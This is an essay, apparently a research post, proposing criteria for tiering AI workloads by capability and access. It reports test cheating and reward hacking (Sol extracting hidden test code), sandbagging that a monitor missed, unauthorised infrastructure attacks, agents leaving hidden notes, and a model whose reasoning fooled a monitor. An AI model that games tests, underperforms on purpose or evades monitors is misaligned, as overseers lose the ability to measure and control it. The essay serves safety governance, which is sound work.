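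In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown proposes reporting performance as a curve against compute and revising preparedness frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. OpenAI already publishes such curves for several hacking tests. But assigning a tier requires a yes-or-no result, so someone has to choose a point on the curve. For internal work, a sensible choice is the largest compute budget the developer plans to give any workload, including parallel copies. Testing at that budget takes a lot of compute, and the result no longer applies once someone approves a longer run.

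### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A result can also depend on how testers score a model that breaks the rules. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks before the model's release and got three very different estimates from the same data.

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
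|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

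An invented example shows why the scoring matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 70 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 per cent, so the time horizon is below 70 hours. Counting it as success gives 70 per cent, so the horizon is above 70 hours. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives three successes in six, so the horizon is exactly 70 hours. The effect was large for Sol because METR had few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating left no data for several of the most informative ones.

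METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Because the direct measurement had failed, METR relied on indirect evidence, which training compute also provides.

METR's standard method is better suited to estimating how long a job someone can hand to a model than to setting safeguard tiers. If a model cheats by extracting hidden source code, the method counts this as a failure and lowers the score, even though it is close to what a developer fears the model will do in the developer's own systems. A developer setting tiers should at least record successful cheating as a separate result.

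Time horizons have other problems as a basis for a fixed threshold. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated tasks included relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that AI R&D-relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR estimated in January that horizons double about every 131 days. At that pace, the gap between its lowest and highest figures for Sol equals roughly 20 months of progress.

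Hacking tests also become less informative over time. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. It also retired two tests it had used to identify High ability, because newer models had become too good at them.

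### Models that recognise a test or underperform

A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both cut their accuracy from about 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On a software engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

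Astra did this when instructed to, and OpenAI reports no sign that it held back in the tests that determined its rating. It also did not hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice test when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor. The result matters more for a future model that scores just below a threshold. If stronger models are better at hiding deliberate mistakes, a low score from a strong model is weaker evidence of low capability than the same score from a weak one.

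Safety training can also unintentionally make a model's score too low. On a biology test with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent, Astra scored 63.3 per cent, largely because it refused many of the questions. Counting refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90 per cent. OpenAI uses the higher figure, so Astra exceeded the threshold, but a company that used the raw score would have concluded that it fell short.

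Recognising a test is a different problem, since a model can do this and still perform at its best. It mainly affects tests of propensity, where a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

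METR found Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably also notice worse misbehavior. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaved less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI also found it better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals.

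### What the tests leave out

A hacking score measures capability, not propensity. Developers run separate alignment tests for propensity, and the results depend heavily on the scenario. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where a model had no permission to look. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But in UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Sol did. A developer using only one of these tests would have put Sol in the stricter tier based on the first, or Astra based on the second.

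Small changes to a scenario also affect the results. In the version of the UK test in Astra's system card, the model took such actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

Anthropic's alignment tests before release also gave it little warning of how Mythos 5 would behave in UK AISI's July tests.

Some models may not get tested at all. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and internal agents that represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". Staff therefore have to guess how capable an internal agent is before they know whether the framework requires them to test it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so whether it had to be tested would have depended on such a guess. A model fine-tuned or distilled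 from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless staff have reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. The Kimi models showed that further training can produce such a jump in hacking ability even when no one intends it.

### Remedies and their limits

Testing during training reduces the delay. OpenAI's framework allows for tests on a checkpoint, a saved version of an unfinished model, if forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous before release. Automated tests are easy to repeat often, but they are also the ones that become less informative over time. The tests that settled Astra's rating required expert supervision and 12 to 41 hours of work by the model on each target. A company couldn't do that for every checkpoint, and a model may gain a new skill between two tests.

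Forecasts can cover some of that gap. The framework calls for extra safeguards when OpenAI expects a model to become Critical. Smaller models and shorter runs can inform these forecasts, but OpenAI underestimated its own research model in July, and smaller runs can't show a skill that first appears in a larger one. OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied on forecasts alone when it restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28. It says it resumed the run after new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

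A safety margin allows for errors in both tests and forecasts. A developer might apply strict safeguards to any model that reaches half the threshold score, but half the score needn't mean half the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same margin could therefore last a year in one part of the scale and only a few months in another. It may be easier to build the margin into the test, for example by allowing ten times as many tokens as any workload will get.

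Treating "cannot rule out" as if the model had crossed the threshold shifts the burden of proof, so strict safeguards apply until the evidence shows that they aren't needed. The weight of a reassuring test result depends on what the developer had reason to expect beforehand. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of models that are Critical and never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that the model is Critical before the test | Chance after the test finds nothing |
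|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 0.4% |

The same clean evaluation result might justify lighter safeguards for the model in the last row but not for the one in the first row. Training compute can help with the first column, because a model trained with far more compute than its predecessors is more likely to have crossed a capability threshold.

This cautious rule led OpenAI to pause many harmless Astra workloads. It could also stop distinguishing between models. Once every leading model gets full marks on the available tests, a developer can't rule out Critical ability for any of them, so the strict tier would cover all recent large models.

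Outside testers have less reason to want a low score, but they work under constraints. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. UK AISI didn't have time to complete its tests of how easily people can monitor Astra when it acts as an agent. Outside testing also moves a dangerous workload to another organisation's computers. The hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July occurred at an outside tester, and in August OpenAI promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls.

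### Gaming either kind of threshold

A developer can stay under a training-compute threshold by training a smaller model and running it for longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute for the same performance. At that rate, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold, would need about seven times as much inference compute to match one trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

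There are limits to how far extra inference compute can make up for less training compute. MIRI found that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget, and that their advantage per token was greater on harder and longer tasks. Long attacks are tasks of this kind, so the substitution would probably work worst for the most dangerous uses. MIRI also notes that developers already train models that are smaller than is optimal for their training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. A model just under a size limit is therefore weak evidence that its developer was trying to avoid the rule.

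If capability scores set the tiers, a developer can lower a model's score by giving it fewer tokens in the test. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* speculates that OpenAI did something like this with Sol. On the published ExploitBench chart, Sol's score was still rising when its curve ended below Anthropic's Mythos 5. At the time, the US government was restricting access to models of about that level. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* offers no direct evidence of intent, and its author admits not knowing whether the theory is true. OpenAI also published the rising curve, which suggests it was not trying to hide what more tokens could do, and it still rated Sol High in cybersecurity.

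Even a developer acting in good faith has a lot of discretion over a capability threshold, because it chooses the tests, the budget, the scoring and the pass mark. OpenAI replaced two of its biology tests when it assessed Astra, and based the new tests' provisional pass marks partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Its framework also lets it adjust the safeguards a capability level requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm wouldn't rise meaningfully. A company can reduce its discretion by fixing the budget and scoring rules before it sees any results, and by having people outside the project team choose them.

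## What tiering criteria fit the evidence better?

A better rule would rate each workload by what its model can do and what it can access, then add protection where safeguards are off or the model has already misbehaved. Training compute would only substitute for test results that don't exist yet. The scheme below is an original proposal, but most of its parts have precedents in published work.

### Published schemes that grade the work

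According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' frameworks typically take into account the setting where a model will run only after the model has crossed a capability threshold. A capability threshold couldn't have caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the tip took almost no skill.

Several papers base tiers on how AI is used rather than on model scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades AI agents on five tiers of autonomy, starting with agents that can only read or suggest. It assigns the tier to the deployment, so a vendor's certificate for the model isn't enough to set it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) has four tiers based on the likely consequences of failure, and warns that problems arise when people apply safeguards meant for low-tier uses to higher-tier ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates biological AI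 by how capability, accessibility and potential consequences interact. It places a system that runs laboratory experiments by itself in the High tier because the system's risk grows with its autonomy, however sophisticated any single output is.

Biologists have graded containment in this way for decades. The main US guidelines (BMBL) have four levels. According to *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, the level depends on how infectious and transmissible the microbe is, how severe a disease it causes, where it came from, and what work is being done with it. The same microbe can therefore need different containment in different experiments. When there is too little data to judge the risk, the guidelines call for more safeguards than may be necessary.

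Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are loosely based on biosafety levels but apply to AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company's policy 50 per cent for how precisely it defines containment. The ASL-2 requirements were detailed, but those for ASL-3, which covered Anthropic's latest models, were mostly stated as outcomes and examples. In any tiering scheme, staff can't apply a strict tier in practice if they don't know what it requires.

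*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training data. It sorts pathogen data into levels by how much training a model on each type would probably add to its dangerous capabilities. A developer could use these levels to decide when a training run counts as specialised, which METR's template leaves open.

The analogy with biology is limited because an AI model, unlike a virus, could search its sandbox for flaws or leave notes for later models. A clean record is therefore better evidence of safety for a laboratory than for a sandbox.

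### The proposed scheme

The proposed scheme rates each model low, high or critical in each dangerous domain. High and critical correspond to OpenAI's thresholds, and low means anything below them. The ratings have to be separate because a model's level can differ between domains. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links to a report that GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are both Critical in cybersecurity, but that only Astra is High in AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity rating should count for any workload with tools, because a model can use hacking skills whatever its task. The biology rating matters only where the task or the tools involve biology.

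A model's training compute sets its minimum rating until its tests are finished. An untested model starts with at least the highest rating of any tested model that the developer trained with the same compute or less. A model trained with more compute than any model yet tested starts at critical. Suppose a developer has rated a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP low and another trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP high. An untested model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would start at low or higher, and one trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would start at critical.

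Two further rules can raise the provisional rating. A fine-tuned or distilled model takes the rating of its parent or teacher if that is higher. Specialised training in a dangerous field or for persistence raises the rating one level until the model has been tested at the token budget the developer plans to use. Once the tests are complete, the measured rating replaces the provisional one, regardless of the model's scale.

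The scheme then rates the workload's access:

- Sealed means that the model produces text but has no tools.
- Contained means that it can run code or use tools in a sandbox with no intended route out, though it may share internal services with other workloads.
- Open means that it can reach the internet, real credentials or company systems.

A very long run, or a large group of agents that can communicate, moves a contained workload into the open column. The tier comes from this grid:

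| Capability rating | Sealed | Contained | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic | Basic | Guarded |
| High | Basic | Guarded | Strict |
| Critical | Guarded | Strict | Strict |

The workload goes up one tier if the developer has switched off safeguards that the model normally runs with. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company had done this with its agents during the Hugging Face incident. The workload also goes up one tier if the model, a close relative or the training environment has a record of unauthorised action. It cannot go above Strict.

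The basic tier would require a sandbox that blocks outbound traffic by default and automated review of the records after the run. The guarded tier would also require a monitor that can stop a run in progress. The strict tier would require two independent layers of isolation, approval from someone outside the project, and a check before launch that the isolation holds. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to run this kind of check. The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

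### Other ways to combine the inputs

A simpler rule would give each input its own tier and let the highest one decide. Nobody could then offset a dangerous input with several harmless ones. The rule over-protects a great deal, though, because a critical model with no tools and a feeble model with a web browser would both be in the strict tier. If each of five inputs were high in a fifth of workloads, independently of the others, the share of workloads in the strict tier would be

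1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

It can also miss combinations of moderate inputs. A model rated high that runs for several days in a sandbox with a shared service might be a serious risk even if no single input is at the top of its scale.

Adding points takes every input into account, but the total can be low even when one input is dangerous. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores a company's in-house agents on twelve dimensions, including how many systems the agent reaches, how sensitive its data is and whether it controls other agents. Suppose a company scored each dimension from one to three and added the scores. An agent with the widest possible reach and the lowest score on everything else would get 14 out of 36, only two points above the minimum.

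*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a weighted version:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here I is impact (up to 10), A is autonomy (up to 5) and T is the risk from tool access (up to 20). The maximum score is 38, and an agent needs at least 15.2 to leave the lowest tier. The paper points out that tool access can't move an agent out of that tier by itself, since it adds at most 8 points. A fully autonomous agent with the maximum tool score and an impact of 2 gets 6 + 8 = 14 and stays in the lowest tier. Before July 2026, a reviewer might well have given Haiku's form-filling task a low impact score too.

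*Recursive Governance* usefully separates an agent's tier from the decision to quarantine it. A top-tier agent keeps working until a failure elsewhere reaches it, because nobody could use top-tier agents if their tier alone put them in quarantine. The proposed scheme follows the same principle, so a strict tier determines how work proceeds without stopping it.

A grid of capability and access fits the evidence better because each multiplies the other's effects. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a related principle, in which outside users get less access as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. But a grid gives the wrong tier if someone misjudges a model's access, and models sometimes widen their own access. The proposed scheme therefore puts a critical model in a sealed workload in the guarded tier rather than the basic one. Grids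 also have sharp cutoffs, so one point on a hacking test can move an open workload from guarded to strict. The scheme's treatment of misbehaviour is also crude, since it adds one tier whether a model broke the rules once or in most of its runs.

### Six workloads under three rules

The table illustrates three rules using six invented workloads. The scale rule puts small models in the basic tier, mid-sized ones in guarded and large ones in strict. The capability rule assigns the same three tiers to models rated low, high and critical in hacking, respectively. "Under" and "over" mean that a rule sets a tier below or above the one the workload needs, which is a matter of judgement.

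| Workload | Hacking rating and access | Tier needed | Scale rule | Capability rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model answering exam questions without tools | Critical, sealed | Basic | Strict (over) | Strict (over) | Guarded (over) |
| Small cyber-tuned model with network access | High, open | Strict | Basic (under) | Guarded (under) | Strict |
| Mid-sized research model trained for persistence, taking a hacking test with safeguards off | High at an early checkpoint, contained | Strict | Guarded (under) | Guarded (under) | Strict |
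| Small general model filling in forms on the live internet | Low, open | Guarded | Basic (under) | Basic (under) | Guarded |
| Large model writing code on company systems | Critical, open | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Mid-sized model learning office tasks, with a shared software service | Low, contained | Guarded | Guarded | Basic (under) | Basic (under) |

Each rule over-protects one workload, but the scale rule under-protects three, the capability rule four, and the combined rule one. The combined rule also over-protects the exam by one tier instead of two.

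These counts can't show how often each rule would fail in practice. Several workloads resemble incidents from 2026 in which size was a poor guide, and the judgements about which tier each workload needs come from the same reasoning as the grid. A real company would have many more workloads like the large coding agent, where all three rules agree. In a fairer test, a developer would apply each rule to its past workloads and see which one would have put those that went wrong in a strict enough tier.

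The combined rule under-protects the office tasks, which is a real weakness. In OpenAI's May training runs, agents with similarly mundane tasks left notes for one another in the package service. If someone had noticed and recorded this, the next run would have moved up to guarded, but the rule would have missed the first occurrence. A developer could close the gap by making every contained workload guarded. That would include most reinforcement learning, so whether to do it depends on what monitoring costs.

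### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored gives a simple formula for the overall overhead:

overhead = 0.20 × share of inference compute monitored

Anthropic reported a similar cost for a different kind of safeguard. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised inference costs by about 25 per cent.

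| Share of inference compute monitored | Overhead at 20% | Overhead at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 12% | 15% |
| 100% | 20% | 25% |

At OpenAI's rate, raising monitoring coverage from 60 to 100 per cent would cost a developer about $8 million for every $100 million it spends on internal inference. If the developer had a fixed number of chips for inference and monitoring together, full coverage would leave room for about 83 per cent (1 ÷ 1.2) as much other inference as it could run with no monitoring.

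The shares are of compute, not workloads, so a tier with a tenth of the workloads could use half the inference compute if it contained the longest runs. OpenAI also says that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company didn't say how much of its total compute the August system covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell which row of the table it was in.

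Monitoring may come to need less compute. Anthropic found that a detector could reuse computation the main model was already doing, and the best version of the detector added only one layer's worth of compute. That detector looked for dangerous requests from users, which is probably easier than deciding whether a week of agent activity broke a rule.

People's time may be scarcer than compute. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand for staff to review. At 30 minutes each, those 100 false alarms would take 50 hours of work a day.

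### One high baseline for all tool-using work

Since full monitoring takes no more than about a quarter of inference compute, a developer could drop the tiers and protect all work that involves tools to the same high standard. Nobody would have to argue about whether a workload was dangerous, and no team could gain by describing its work as harmless. The standard would also cover the form-filling model and the one learning office tasks.

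OpenAI has moved in this direction. By November 18 it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes. This is a good monitoring policy because the cost is modest and the incidents of 2026 repeatedly occurred in work that nobody had considered high-risk.

A uniform standard works less well for other safeguards. Many internal uses would have to stop if it banned live internet access, and hardly anyone would use the agents if it required human approval for every action. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes software for running personal agents, rejects approval for every tool call for this reason. The software lets agents use internal tools freely and asks for consent each time they use an external one. Even internal and external tools are hard to separate, because the package service that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet was an internal tool.

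Depending on the same monitor everywhere is also risky. Mythos 5's reasoning once led one of Anthropic's monitors to treat everything as simulated, and the monitor missed nearly all of the model's actions. A flaw like that would affect every workload at once, and would matter most where the model was strong enough to break out. The strongest models therefore need a second layer of isolation that doesn't depend on the monitor, which takes far more work to build than switching a monitor on. OpenAI writes that meeting its new standards for research environments "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

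The best arrangement is probably to give all work with tools real-time monitoring and a network that blocks outbound traffic by default, and to use tiers to decide which workloads get hardened isolation, approval before launch and the most staff attention. In the proposed scheme, this means moving the real-time monitor from the guarded tier to the basic tier for any workload with tools. This arrangement would have covered the office tasks in the table without requiring a strict review.

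### Complexity, delay and mislabelling

A scheme with five inputs is harder to run than a single FLOP threshold, but much of the information it needs already exists in a developer's systems. Software can read a workload's network settings, credentials, token budget and active safeguards, and look up which model it uses and what that model descends from. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its rules require. Similar controls could block a workload from starting until its safeguards match its tier.

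Tiering criteria need a default for missing information. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* labels an unassessed agent "unprofiled" and requires the firm to fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk. A developer could put any workload with missing information in the strict tier, which would give the team a reason to supply it.

People will inevitably disagree about what counts as specialised training or as a record of misbehaviour. A disputed workload should stay in the higher tier until someone who doesn't share the project's deadline decides. OpenAI already refers disagreements about disclosing incidents to its Safety Advisory Group, and a developer could use a similar body to settle disputes about tiers.

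Strict tiers do slow research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, but then had to decide whether each workload could safely resume. Much of the delay came from making these decisions during an emergency. Suppose a company has 500 paused workloads and five reviewers who can each clear ten a week. Clearing them all would take ten weeks, but if 400 matched setups the company had approved in advance, clearing the other 100 would take two weeks.

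Mislabelling is harder to prevent, because a team can save weeks by describing its work as low-risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests a good remedy, which is to classify a system by its logs rather than its configuration. If the settings require a person to approve each action but the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the system is classified as more autonomous than it was configured to be. Developers could classify access the same way. A sandbox documented as contained would count as open if its traffic showed an outside connection, as in the hacking tests in which Anthropic's models were wrongly told they had no internet access.

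Random audits would help too. If a developer checks 5 per cent of its basic-tier workloads and one team mislabels 20 of them in a year, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The penalty for mislabelling a workload could be an audit of everything else the team runs. Auditors may also give in to pressure, as some of Anthropic's reviewers may have when they dismissed valid warnings about training environments. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

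### When to review a tier

A tier assignment should lapse when any of its inputs changes. Further training, a new tool or credential, a longer time limit, and a disabled safeguard should each trigger a review before the work continues. An incident in any workload that uses a related model or the same environment should also trigger a review, because what one agent learns or leaves behind may be available to the next.

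Some of these triggers already exist in rules for reports to regulators. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its model reports at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the model's risk.

Six months is too long to wait between reviews of internal tiers. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 131 days. At that rate, it would grow about 2.6-fold in six months and about 1.6-fold in three. A long reinforcement learning run also needs reviews while it is under way, because a model's behaviour can deteriorate between checkpoints. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes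 to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It then changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

A review should also be able to lower a tier, or the strict tier will slowly fill with harmless work. To move down, the team would need test results at the full token budget and records showing that the model had stayed within its limits. If a faulty training environment caused the higher tier, the team should have to fix the fault and pass a second check. After its overhaul in April, Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass certification again before another training run could use it.

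The compute floor also needs regular revision. To account for better algorithms, a developer should divide the compute figures behind its provisional ratings by about three each year, or by more if its own methods are improving faster.
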